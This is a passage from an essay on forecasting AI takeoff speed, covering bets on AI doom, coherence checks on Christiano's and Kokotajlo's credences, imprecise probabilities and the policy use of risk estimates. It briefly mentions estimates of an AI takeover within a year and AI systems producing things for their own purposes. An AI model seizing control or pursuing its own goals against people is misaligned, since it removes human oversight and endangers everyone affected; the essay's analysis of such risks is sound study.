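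If we ignore interest, that is a good bet for Yudkowsky as long as he gives the end of the world a probability above 50 per cent. But he had the money for 13 years. At a real interest rate of 2 per cent a year, $200 in 2030 is worth about $155 in 2017, and the threshold falls to 35 per cent. At 5.5 per cent the threshold is about zero, so Caplan regarded it mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5 per cent.

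A shorter bet reveals more about credences. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports that Greg Colbourn accepted $250 against $500 with the same end date, less than four years away. At 2 per cent interest, this is worthwhile for Colbourn only if his probability is at least about 46 per cent. He had also taken a €10,000 bet on human extinction by the end of 2027. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* reports that he expected AGI within five years and thought it about 90 per cent likely to bring doom, while the other party put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year. People that far apart can agree on a huge range of terms, so we can infer from their bet only which side of its threshold each of them is on.

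Paying in advance also works only if the pessimist spends the money. If she has to set it aside to be sure of repaying, she gains nothing from having it early, but if she spends it, the optimist may not be repaid. *You can't really bet on doom* adds the problem of timing. Someone who bets on collapse by 2030 loses the bet if the collapse comes in 2032, and still suffers the collapse. The post recommends betting on intermediate events, which happen while money is still useful.

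Caplan has a bet like that with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* gives the terms. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to the end of 2044, world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky breaks even if his probability of winning is one in six. Caplan is the judge, and has promised to count strange production that official statistics might miss, such as AI systems building things in space for their own purposes. However, output can quadruple in 20 years with growth of only about 7 per cent a year, and Karnofsky would win after a slow takeoff just as he would after a fast one. The bet is therefore good evidence about whether the two men expect upheaval, but not about how fast they think takeoff would be.

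Credences also guide choices other than bets. Ramsey observed that anyone who goes to the station is in a sense betting that a train will run. Imagine a grant-maker whose credence is 0.3 that takeoff will be fast and 0.8 that it won't. She is considering two safety projects. One would save $1 million only if takeoff is fast, and the other would save $1 million only if it isn't. She will spend up to $300,000 on the first and $800,000 on the second, so she may spend $1.1 million to save exactly $1 million. She spends the money before takeoff begins, and the loss doesn't require anyone to offer her a bet or survive to settle it.

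### How much is left for slow takeoff

We can use these rules to test the 30 per cent against Christiano's other credences. One commenter in 2021 took him to give slow takeoff 70 per cent. But Christiano also gave 10–20 per cent each to no singularity and to a single power halting growth before four-year doublings begin. If those two outcomes and fast takeoff are mutually exclusive, and none of the figures has an unstated condition, they total 50–70 per cent, which leaves only 30–50 per cent for slow takeoff. Giving slow takeoff 70 per cent would bring the total to at least 120 per cent.

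His other two figures don't reduce the remainder. He gave 10–20 per cent to the "crazier world" that Yudkowsky imagines, but that is presumably part of the 30 per cent for fast takeoff. The other figure is for rapid growth with only moderate automation of thinking, which could be a slow takeoff.

The assumptions may be wrong. A world power stopping growth might be one of the ways to get no singularity, and if the two overlap completely, 50–60 per cent is left for slow takeoff. Alternatively, Christiano may have meant 30 per cent conditional on some kind of takeoff. In that case, the chance of any takeoff is 60–80 per cent, with 18–24 per cent overall for fast takeoff and 42–56 per cent for slow. All of these estimates are coherent, and none gives slow takeoff 70 per cent.

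So in 2021 the best-known advocate of slow takeoff may have thought it less likely than not. He later raised his probability of fast takeoff to 40–50 per cent. If he kept the two other figures and they didn't overlap, his probability of slow takeoff would have dropped to 10–40 per cent.

### How likely an early AGI can be

Credences about timing constrain the 30 per cent as well. Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks fast takeoff has a probability of 0.8 if AGI comes soon and 0.2 if it comes late. Write *s* for her probability that it comes soon. Her overall probability of fast takeoff has to be the average of the two, weighted by how likely each case is:

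0.8 × *s* + 0.2 × (1 − *s*) = 0.3

This gives 0.6 × *s* = 0.1, so *s* is one in six, or about 17 per cent. If she instead says that AGI is equally likely to come soon or late, her overall probability has to be 50 per cent, and keeping it at 30 would be incoherent. The rules don't determine which number she should change. She might raise the 30, lower the 0.8, or lower her probability of an early AGI.

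Christiano seems to pass this test. He said in 2021 that the arguments for AGI within ten years weren't solid enough to support a probability of 20 per cent or more. With these illustrative inputs, a 20 per cent probability of "soon" would give a 32 per cent probability of fast takeoff.

Kokotajlo's 85 per cent can't come from the same inputs, because a weighted average of 0.8 and 0.2 never exceeds 0.8. However early he expects AGI, he must put the probability of fast takeoff above 0.8 in at least one of the two cases. So he disagrees with anyone who accepts these inputs about more than timelines.

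The answer is quite sensitive to the probability of fast takeoff given late AGI. If we lower it from 0.2 to 0.1, an overall 30 per cent requires a 29 per cent chance that AGI arrives soon, and if we raise it to 0.3, that chance must be zero. Someone who hasn't thought hard about takeoff in the 2050s may therefore not know what her 30 per cent implies about when AGI will arrive.

### What an early superintelligence would imply

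In November 2026 Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. The rules of probability don't require this to fit the 30 per cent he gave years earlier, since people can change their minds, and Bayes' rule describes how they should. But someone who holds both figures at the same time has to make them fit. Fast takeoff is at least as probable as fast takeoff together with an early superintelligence, so:

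probability of fast takeoff ≥ probability of early superintelligence × probability of fast takeoff given early superintelligence

If developers don't slow down, the first factor, the probability of an early superintelligence, is one in three. If an early superintelligence guaranteed a fast takeoff, the probability of a fast takeoff would then be at least 33 per cent, so a credence of 30 per cent would be too low.

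An early superintelligence doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff. At today's growth rate, output will almost certainly not have completed a four-year doubling by November 2027. For takeoff to be fast, output must then double within a single year before it completes a doubling over four, and that could easily not happen. If output grows 3 per cent a year in 2026 and 2027, then 40 per cent a year for two years while robots build factories, and only then doubles in one year, takeoff is slow because the four-year doubling came first. Takeoff also isn't fast if output never doubles within a year.

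An AI takeover might also leave no human economy to measure. Christiano told Patel that if developers go full speed ahead without precautions that would significantly slow them, the risk of a takeover within the year is "significantly more" than 10 per cent. He puts the chance of superintelligence that soon at one in three, so if only a superintelligence could take over, he must expect a takeover within the year in more than three in ten of the futures where one arrives by then. Whether those futures count as fast takeoffs depends on whether output includes what the AI makes for itself.

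Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of fast takeoff given early superintelligence is 80 per cent. A person's overall probability of fast takeoff must then be at least 27 per cent. To keep it at 30 per cent, she would have to give fast takeoff only a 5 per cent chance in the futures where superintelligence takes longer than a year. If she gave it 30 per cent in those futures, her overall probability would be 47 per cent.

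All of this assumes that nobody slows down. If we include the illustrative chances of a slowdown used earlier, the unconditional chance of early superintelligence is 22 per cent, and the floor drops to about 18 per cent. So Christiano could still coherently hold 30 per cent in late 2026. But unless he expects a slowdown or a long delay between superintelligence and growth, he would have to think fast takeoff very unlikely in every other future, which would be an odd combination of views.

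### Does slow takeoff need too many things to go right?

A conjunction can't be more probable than any of its parts. Bensinger, trying to reconstruct Yudkowsky's reasoning, used this rule in arguing that a slow takeoff needs many things to go right together. It needs capable AI, wide deployment and willing regulators. Researchers must also choose to build such AI before they build superintelligence, and the first groups to have it may need to care more about transforming the economy than about further research. As an illustration, if there were seven independent steps and each had an 80 per cent chance, all seven would happen only 21 per cent of the time.

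The multiplication is correct if each 80 per cent is the probability of a step given that all the earlier steps have happened. People find such probabilities hard to estimate. They tend to judge each step by today's conditions and forget that the sixth would probably be easy once the first five had happened. If AI could already double the economy, for example, firms would have a strong incentive to deploy it, and governments would be under strong pressure to let them. If each step has a 97 per cent chance given the ones before, the probability of all seven is 81 per cent.

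Yudkowsky himself has named this error the multiple-stage fallacy. In a well-known example from 2015, the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him roughly even odds at each, and arrived at about 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination, and winning the early stages made the later ones much easier.

Christiano's model in *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* shows how the same growth can produce both a four-year doubling of the economy and a later one-year doubling. If AI output triples every year, the economy will already have doubled over four years by the time it doubles in one.

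Some of Bensinger's steps count equally against fast takeoff. His first step requires world output to double within a year at some point. If it never does, takeoff isn't fast either, so the probability lost at this step goes to neither side.

A fast takeoff can be split into steps too. Weaker AI must fail to transform the economy, some group must then make a large advance, the resulting AI must get access to factories and energy, output must double within a year, and someone must survive to measure it. If each of these five steps has a probability of 80 per cent, fast takeoff has a probability of 33 per cent. Slow takeoff had 21 per cent, which leaves 46 per cent for futures that are neither. Anyone who thinks that is too high has underestimated at least one of the other two. Adding up the alternatives is a useful check on any estimate made by multiplying the probabilities of many steps.

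Bensinger may still be right that slow takeoff is a narrow target. The four-year doubling follows automatically only if AI output grows slowly enough, and in Christiano's model quadrupling every year is already too fast. But estimating how fast AI output will grow requires evidence about AI, which counting steps doesn't provide.

### Coherent, reasonable and calibrated

Credences of 1 per cent in fast takeoff and 99 per cent in its negation are coherent, as are 30 and 70, or 99 and 1. The axioms only constrain how credences relate to one another, not how they relate to evidence about chimpanzees, computer chips or economic growth. The argument from accuracy can't choose between these pairs either, because which of any two is more accurate depends on whether fast takeoff happens. A reasonable credence also has to fit the evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether evidence ever supports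 only one reasonable credence or whether two people with the same evidence can reasonably differ, but they agree that coherence alone isn't enough to determine which credence is reasonable.

Calibration, unlike coherence, depends on what happens. For example, three weather forecasters might work in a town where it rains on 30 days out of 100. Anna says 30 per cent every day. Ben says 60 per cent on 40 of the days, and it rains on 24 of them. He says 10 per cent on the other 60 days, and it rains on 6 of them. Clara says 90 per cent every day. All three are coherent, because they give the chance of a dry day as 100 per cent minus the chance of rain, but only Anna and Ben are calibrated, because it rains as often as they forecast.

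| Forecaster (illustrative) | Calibrated? | Average Brier score for rain |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | 0.21 |
| Ben | Yes | 0.15 |
| Clara | No | 0.57 |

Clara is coherent but badly wrong. Anna is calibrated, but her forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella today. Ben is also calibrated, and his score is better because he can tell wet days from dry ones. The Brier score therefore rewards both calibration and the ability to separate cases where something happens from cases where it doesn't.

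A hundred days of weather are enough to show the fault in Clara's forecasts, but takeoff will provide only one result. If it is fast, Kokotajlo's 85 per cent will score 0.02 and Christiano's original 30 per cent will score 0.49. If it isn't, Kokotajlo will score 0.72 and Christiano 0.09. One of them will look much better than the other, but the result will be weak evidence about who judged better, because a fast takeoff is only about 2.8 times as probable on Kokotajlo's figure as on Christiano's, and any other outcome is only about 4.7 times as probable on Christiano's.

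## Whether thin evidence supports a single number

An engineer who has spun a wheel 10,000 times and seen it stop on red 3,000 times would give red a 30 per cent chance on the next spin. In 2018, Christiano gave fast takeoff the same probability. The rules of coherence apply equally to both numbers, but the engineer's rests on thousands of observations, while Christiano's rests on a few arguments about chimpanzees, nuclear weapons and growth.

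### Weight and resilience

The economist John Maynard Keynes described this difference in 1921. New evidence can raise or lower a probability, but either way it adds to what Keynes called the weight of the evidence, which is how much a person has to go on. He also thought that some probabilities can't be given a number, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* recounts.

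A credence based on weightier evidence is usually more resilient, meaning that new evidence would move it less. If the wheel stops on red once more, the observed frequency rises from 30 to 30.007 per cent. If the engineer had seen only ten spins, three of them red, one more red would raise it from 30 to 36 per cent.

Takeoff can't be repeated, but a forecaster can estimate how far her credence will move. Suppose, for illustration, that she sees a 25 per cent chance that it will rise to 60 per cent over the next two years and a 75 per cent chance that it will fall to 20. The average is 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 20, or 30, which matches her current credence, as coherence requires. Her 30 per cent is far less resilient than the engineer's, which will still be almost exactly 30 in two years. Resilience isn't always a virtue, though, because a dogmatist's credence also hardly moves when he ignores the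 evidence.

Also in 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. The wheel is a case of risk, and takeoff is clearly one of Knightian uncertainty. It is much less clear whether a person facing such uncertainty should still have a precise credence.

### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg published the best-known hard case in 1961. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red. The other 60 are blue or yellow, in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one marble, and each of these bets pays $100:

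| Bet | Wins if the marble is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 |
| II | blue | somewhere from 0 to 2/3 |
| III | red or yellow | somewhere from 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III. No precise credences can produce both choices if the person only wants the better chance of $100. If she prefers I, she must think red more probable than blue. But if she prefers IV, she must think "blue or yellow" more probable than "red or yellow", and since both include yellow, she must think blue more probable than red.

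She may just dislike betting on unknown chances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the pattern as robust in many experiments, though some later studies found it less often. It also reports Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein's explanation that people have learned that anyone who offers them a bet probably knows something they don't, and they apply that suspicion to the urn. Nobody set the speed of takeoff to win money from forecasters, so any good reason to treat the 30 per cent for takeoff differently from the 30 per cent for the wheel would have to come from the evidence itself rather than from suspicion.

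### The case for a range

The philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce and the statistician Peter Walley argued that thin evidence can warrant an imprecise credence, a range or set of probabilities rather than a single number.

The argument for imprecise credences starts from the premise that a credence should reflect how much evidence there is, how specific it is and which way it points. Defenders of precise credences can accept this, because the credences about the wheel and takeoff already differ in resilience. But that difference doesn't justify preferring bet I to bet II, so anyone who finds the preference reasonable has to justify it some other way.

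The next premise is that some evidence doesn't single out a number. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. No statistics or symmetries help us work out how probable it is that the next object will be toothpaste, and a faster computer wouldn't help. The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield disagrees with the premise. She holds that evidence always supports a precise credence, though people may be unable to work it out. For takeoff, it is hard to see what the calculation would be, since it would require saying exactly how much weight to give the jump from chimps to humans relative to the history of technology.

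The third premise is that it is a mistake to have a number if the evidence doesn't single one out. The philosopher Mark Kaplan called this mistake the sin of false precision. This premise seems the weakest part of the argument. One could say instead that any number compatible with the evidence is permissible. Christiano could then say 30 per cent and an equally careful colleague could say 20 or 45, without either claiming that the evidence forced the choice.

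Joyce argues that someone who accepts all three premises should hold every probability that the evidence doesn't exclude. He compares these probabilities to the opinions of a committee. Each member has precise credences and updates them by Bayes' rule, and the person believes whatever all the members agree on. If the members' credences in fast takeoff run from 10 to 50 per cent, the person thinks it no more likely than not, but has no view on whether it is more likely than drawing a red marble from Ellsberg's urn.

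If someone can't choose between a bet on fast takeoff and a bet on drawing a red marble from an urn, adding red marbles can show whether she thinks the two equally likely. If she does, one more red marble will make her favour red. If she still can't choose after five have been added, her credence is imprecise. Her buying and selling prices will also differ. De Finetti assumed that a person would buy and sell a ticket at the same price. On Walley's account, someone with a range of 10–50 per cent pays up to $10 for a ticket worth $100 if takeoff is fast, sells one for $50 or more, and declines to trade in between.

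Giving a range instead of a single number also has problems. A person who can't say why her credence is 30 per cent rather than 31 usually can't say why her range starts at 10 rather than 9. The width of a range also doesn't measure the weight of evidence. After hearing two equally reliable witnesses contradict each other, a person has more evidence than before, but her range may be just as wide.

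### Two bets that are silly to refuse together

Elga himself thinks that perfectly rational people always have precise credences, because he can find no acceptable account of how anyone should act on a range. His argument uses two bets offered one after the other. Here it is with payoffs changed to suit a range of 10–50 per cent for fast takeoff:

- Bet A loses $20 if takeoff is fast and wins $10 if it isn't.
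- Bet B wins $25 if takeoff is fast and loses $5 if it isn't.

Anyone who takes both bets gains $5 whatever happens. A person with a precise credence will never refuse both, because A is worth taking if her credence is below 33 per cent and B is worth taking if it is above 17 per cent. But for someone with a range of 10–50 per cent, the expected value of A runs from a $7 gain to a $5 loss, and that of B from a $2 loss to a $10 gain. Each bet is worth taking on some credences in her range but not on others, so refusing each seems permissible. She can therefore end up turning down a guaranteed $5, even if she knows from the start that she will be offered both bets.

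Elga considers several ways out for a person whose credence is a range. She could bet according to the middle of her range, but then she would value a $100 ticket at exactly $30, which is as precise as the credence she said the evidence couldn't support. Her range could narrow whenever she acts, but then choosing to wear a raincoat would make her more confident of rain. She could plan to take B if she refuses A, but Elga objects that the money at stake in B is the same whether or not she was ever offered A, so a person who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two cases differently.

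Elga later conceded in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that one rule does escape. Under this rule, she predicts her own later choices and picks the option with the best worst-case expected value. If she takes A, she will then take B, because that guarantees $5 while refusing it risks an expected loss of $5. If she refuses A, she will refuse B too and end up with nothing. So she takes both. However, the rule sometimes requires a person to pay to avoid relevant information.

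In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler similarly finds that at least one imprecise theory satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) reject the principle as too strong and argue that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of choices. Elga's argument therefore shows that judging each choice separately by a range can waste money, but not that ranges are irrational. A grant-maker makes the same mistake if she rejects one project because takeoff may well be fast, and the next because it may well be slow. She can avoid it by considering the two projects together.

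### Evidence that widens a range

The philosopher Roger White raised a stranger problem, called dilation. Suppose somebody who knows how takeoff will turn out paints over the markings on a fair coin, then writes the true answer, "fast" or "not fast", on the heads side and the false answer on the tails side. You can't tell which side is heads. You toss the coin, and it lands with "fast" facing up.

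Before the toss, your credence in heads was 50 per cent. The coin has landed with "fast" facing up, so it is showing heads if takeoff will be fast and tails if it won't. Your credence in heads must now equal your credence in fast takeoff. If that is a range of 10–50 per cent, so is your credence in heads. Had the coin landed with "not fast" facing up, your credence in heads would have been 50–90 per cent. If your range for fast takeoff is 0–100 per cent, your credence in heads becomes 0–100 per cent whichever word faces up. You therefore know before looking at the coin that looking will replace a well-founded credence of 50 per cent with that range.

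That seems to break the reflection principle, under which people should believe now whatever they know they will reasonably believe later. Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that defenders of ranges must either give a compelling reason to reject the principle or admit that the rational credences in White's case are precise.

But the toss is evidence for people with precise credences too. Someone who is 30 per cent confident of fast takeoff should also drop her credence in heads from 50 to 30 per cent when she sees "fast". The toss is irrelevant only to somebody whose credence in fast takeoff is exactly 50 per cent. So each committee member has good reason to move, and the range widens because they move to different places. Eva and Stern add in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar losses of opinion occur in a much broader class of theories, not just those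 with imprecise credences. This makes dilation less embarrassing, but a person with a range still can't always expect free information to help her decisions, or at least not to harm them, as a person with precise credences can.

### Ranges that never move

A very wide range can also make learning impossible. Suppose someone starts with a range of 0–100 per cent for fast takeoff and then sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. The probabilities of 0 and 100 per cent don't change, and the updated probabilities between them still fill the range. No amount of such evidence changes the range, a problem philosophers call belief inertia. Vallinder argues in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that it affects imprecise credences quite generally.

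A range that excludes 0 and 100 per cent does move in response to evidence. The same evidence turns 10–50 per cent into 31–80 per cent. Three independent pieces of evidence of that strength turn even 1–99 per cent into 39 to almost 100 per cent. Walley accepted that evidence cannot change complete ignorance, but thought that starting from near-ignorance could still lead to reasonable conclusions. The philosopher Susanna Rinard concluded that 0–100 per cent is never a legitimate state of belief. Seamus Bradley argues that some imprecise theories do better than ordinary probability on both learning and coherence.

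These replies make learning possible but give up some of the original motivation, because a person who leaves out the extremes so that she can learn isn't just holding every probability that the evidence allows. Evidence that every committee member interprets in the same way moves a range without bringing its ends closer together in odds. For the 10–50 per cent range, the odds at the top are nine times those at the bottom, both before and after the evidence. Narrowing the range requires evidence that the members interpret differently, or a reason to dismiss some of them.

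### Possibilities nobody has listed

All of this assumes that the forecaster can list the possibilities. Christiano's test classifies every future as either fast or not fast, but people arrive at a probability by imagining particular futures, and they can't imagine them all. Suppose a forecaster is 80 per cent confident that the real future resembles one she has imagined, and gives fast takeoff a 30 per cent chance if it does. If she has no idea how likely fast takeoff is otherwise, her overall credence could be anywhere from 24 per cent (0.8 × 0.3) to 44 per cent (0.24 + 0.2).

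Philosophers call this problem unawareness, and it is worse when estimating the consequences of actions. Some effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their resources, have concluded that impartial altruism gives no reason to prefer one action to another. They argue that every action has distant effects nobody has thought of. If those effects have only imprecise probabilities, the expected good of any action may range from very negative to very positive.

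*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum that takes its title from Elga's paper, rejects this argument because the argument relies on imprecise credences. Elga's objection alone doesn't justify that rejection, since he has conceded that one rule for acting on a range of probabilities survives it. A more modest reply to the argument is that most decisions don't depend on the total good of the universe. A company deciding whether to insure itself against a fast takeoff needs to consider its own losses, many of which it can list.

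### Should policymakers ignore these numbers?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor accept that probabilities of unique events can make sense in principle. But they argue that nobody has a good basis for estimating the probability of human extinction from AI. Much of their argument also applies to takeoff speed.

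In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can use past accidents involving similar drivers, but no past events are similar enough to AI catastrophe. An astronomer can combine physics with thousands of observed small impacts to estimate the danger from large asteroids, but there is no comparable theory of technology and governance. That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Similarly, titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI would probably give a tiny risk of extinction, but the data would come from today's AI, not the systems people are worried about.

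Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record doesn't solve the problem either. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never goes below 1 per cent. It would take around a trillion forecasts to tell reliably from their Brier scores which was better. This argument is sound for tiny probabilities, but it doesn't carry over to 30 per cent. If one forecaster says 30 per cent on questions where the true probability is 15 per cent, and another says 15, about 60 independent questions are enough to give the better one a 95 per cent chance of a better score. But nobody knows which 60 questions would test the skill needed to forecast takeoff.

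They also make a separate political argument that a government restricting people's freedom owes them reasons, and that a number nobody can explain isn't a reason. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

A common reply is that decisions imply probabilities anyway. A government that declines to take a precaution acts as if the danger were too improbable to justify it, even if no minister mentions a number. One reader commented under the essay that uncertainty also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, argues that stated probabilities let others check who has been right and can complement scenario planning.

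The reply is correct but limited. A choice, like a bet, shows only whether someone's probability is above or below a threshold, and perhaps not even that if they were following a rule about rights or burdens of proof. The reply also doesn't meet the demand for reasons. A minister who states a probability of 30 per cent makes her assumption visible, but citizens may still ask where the number came from.

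Events since 2024 have made both positions harder to hold in their simple forms. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that AI milestones were easier to forecast than AI risks, and that if any risk estimates deserved attention, they were those of forecasting experts rather than AI experts. Williams (2026) recalls in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament thought it only 2.3 per cent likely that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI system reached that standard in July 2025. This supports the view that AI forecasts are unreliable, but it also counts against relying on the low ones. Williams is sceptical of an imminent superintelligence, but he thinks sceptics must allow that they may be wrong, and that this should weigh heavily on collective decisions.

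In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) concede that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check anyone's calibration. They advise planners not to optimise around a point estimate. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how probable it is, and the study recommends treating advanced AI the same way. But no government can prepare for everything, and choosing which scenarios are plausible enough to plan for requires a rough judgement of probability.

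Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would use several numbers instead of one. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, your evidence for a star covers one side in six and your evidence against covers two. Lohn calls the first figure, 17 per cent, the belief in a star. The plausibility is the share the contrary evidence doesn't rule out, which is four sides in six, or 67 per cent. The probability, judged from the sides you have seen, is one in three.

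The same method shows that a probability of 30 per cent can rest on very different amounts of evidence. In an invented example, one forecaster assigns 30 per cent to evidence for fast takeoff, 70 per cent to evidence against it and nothing to ignorance, while another assigns 3 per cent, 7 per cent and 90 per cent. Lohn divides the evidence for by the total evidence, so both forecasters get a probability of 30 per cent, but the plausibility is 30 per cent in the first case and 93 per cent in the second. He admits that these quantities may be no easier to estimate than probabilities, and that different formulas for combining experts' answers can give quite different results. The method seems more useful for finding out what an expert means than for calculating what to do.

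### When the number changes the decision

Suppose a precaution costs *c* and prevents a loss *L* that would otherwise happen if takeoff is fast. If the probability of fast takeoff is *p*, the expected loss without the precaution is *p* × *L*. The precaution is worth buying when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, that is, when *p* is greater than *c*/*L*.

Each of the four illustrative precautions below would prevent a loss of $100 million. The last two columns give the results of applying two rules to a probability range of 10–50 per cent. The cautious rule is to choose the option with the lowest worst-case expected cost across the range. The strict rule is to buy only if buying has the lower expected cost at every probability in the range.

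| Cost | Threshold | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | Cautious rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 5% | Buy | Buy | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| $20 million | 20% | Don't | Buy | Buy | Buy | Don't |
| $40 million | 40% | Don't | Don't | Buy | Buy | Don't |
| $60 million | 60% | Don't | Don't | Don't | Don't | Don't |

People who put the probability of fast takeoff at 10, 30 or 50 per cent would all take the least expensive precautions and reject the most expensive ones. They need a better estimate only when the probability above which a precaution is worth taking lies between 10 and 50 per cent.

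Following the cautious rule amounts to using the probability at the top of the range, and following the strict rule amounts to using the one at the bottom. Using the middle of the range gives the same answers as 30 per cent. Levi's rule permits either taking or declining the $20 million and $40 million precautions, because some probabilities in the range favour taking each one and others favour declining it. Someone who uses a range therefore still has to make a judgement, but about which rule to follow instead of which probability to use. Someone who puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, will choose a rule close to the strict one.

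If the possible loss is enormous, even a very low probability can justify a precaution. A $1 billion precaution against a $100 trillion loss is worth buying at any probability above 1 in 100,000. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. At a probability of 30 per cent, or even 10, the chance is no longer tiny, and the argument depends on whether the precaution works. If it prevents the loss only half the time, the probability needed to justify it doubles, and if it makes matters worse, no probability of fast takeoff can justify it.

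Resilience also matters because it determines how much a buyer could gain by waiting. A credence of 30 per cent is too low to justify buying the $40 million precaution. If that credence comes from the engineer's wheel, waiting won't help. But the forecaster described earlier has a 25 per cent chance of reaching 60 per cent within two years, and the precaution would then be worth $60 million. The option to buy later is worth 0.25 × $20 million, or $5 million, to her, provided that takeoff doesn't begin while she waits. Two people with the same credence can therefore have good reason to act differently, even if neither uses a range.

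### How to report a thin estimate

A useful report of an estimate based on thin evidence gives a number, a range, some idea of how resilient the number is, and the evidence that would change it. The range needs an explanation, since it could mean the probabilities the forecaster finds defensible, the answers other experts give, or how far she expects her estimate to move. Lohn suggests also asking every forecaster how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

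Sarma and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on concrete developments that would change the number. Their examples are AI systems that complete multi-week software projects without help, and the automation of more than half of AI research.

A forecaster might put the probability of fast takeoff at 30 per cent but say she could defend anything from 10 to 50. She might also say that she will raise her estimate to 45 per cent if AI is doing more than half of AI research by the end of 2028 while world growth is still below 4 per cent, and lower it to 20 per cent otherwise. Readers can then check whether her figures are consistent. They are consistent only if she gives that trigger a 40 per cent chance, because 0.4 × 45 + 0.6 × 20 is 30. If she thinks the trigger is 80 per cent likely, her current estimate should be 40 per cent.

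## Starting probabilities for an event with few precedents

Bayes' rule updates a prior, the probability a person holds before considering some piece of evidence, but it does not supply one. Suppose a forecaster knows what "fast takeoff" means but has not yet heard the arguments about chimpanzees, nuclear weapons or self-improving AI. She could set her prior by dividing her belief evenly among the possibilities, extrapolating from a run of past observations, or looking up how often similar things have happened. Each method requires a choice that can move her prior from a few per cent to more than half.

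### Dividing belief evenly

Under the principle of indifference, which Keynes named but did not much like, people give equal probabilities to alternatives when they know of no reason to favour one over another. If a forecaster's alternatives are that takeoff will be fast or that it won't, fast takeoff gets one half. If they are fast takeoff, slow takeoff and no explosion of growth, it gets one third. If she then splits fast takeoff into near misses and abrupt cases, two of her four alternatives are fast, and fast takeoff gets one half again. One third is close to Christiano's 30 per cent, but it doesn't support his figure, because it depends entirely on how she drew up the list.

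The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives a well-known example of the same problem with quantities. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If every length is equally likely, half the cubes have sides under six inches. These cubes have faces smaller than a quarter of a square foot, so if every face area is equally likely, they make up a quarter of the total. If every volume is equally likely, they make up an eighth.

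If a forecaster spreads her belief evenly over the possible takeoffs, the probability she gives a fast one depends on how she measures them. Suppose, for illustration, that the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence will take between a hundredth of a year (about four days) and 100 years. She can spread her belief evenly over the length in years, over its logarithm, which gives every tenfold range the same share, or over the speed, which is 1 divided by the length.

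| Belief spread evenly over | Chance of a takeoff under one year |
|---|---|
| Length in years | about 1% |
| Logarithm of the length | 50% |
| Speed | about 99% |

The logarithm seems the most natural choice for someone who doesn't know whether to think in days or decades, but the answer then depends on the shortest takeoff she considers possible. Setting that minimum at a tenth of a year lowers the chance of a takeoff under one year from 50 to 33 per cent, while setting it at a thousandth of a year, or about nine hours, raises the chance to 60 per cent.

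The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to save the principle of indifference by requiring the same answer to every equivalent version of a problem. Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, argues that this attempt fails and that examples of this kind still refute the principle in its general form. The principle works well enough for a prize behind one of three doors, where few people would propose another way to divide up the possibilities, but takeoff has no such obvious division.

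### The rule of succession

In the 18th century the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if she knows only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the sun has some fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and that every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. If something has happened in *s* out of *n* trials, the probability that it happens in the next one is then:

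(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability that an event will happen on the next trial as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *s* is the number of times it has happened in *n* trials. This is equivalent to adding two imaginary trials to the record, one in which the event happens and one in which it doesn't. For an event that has never happened, the probability is 1/(*n* + 2), which is about 8 per cent after ten trials and about 1 per cent after a hundred, but never reaches zero.

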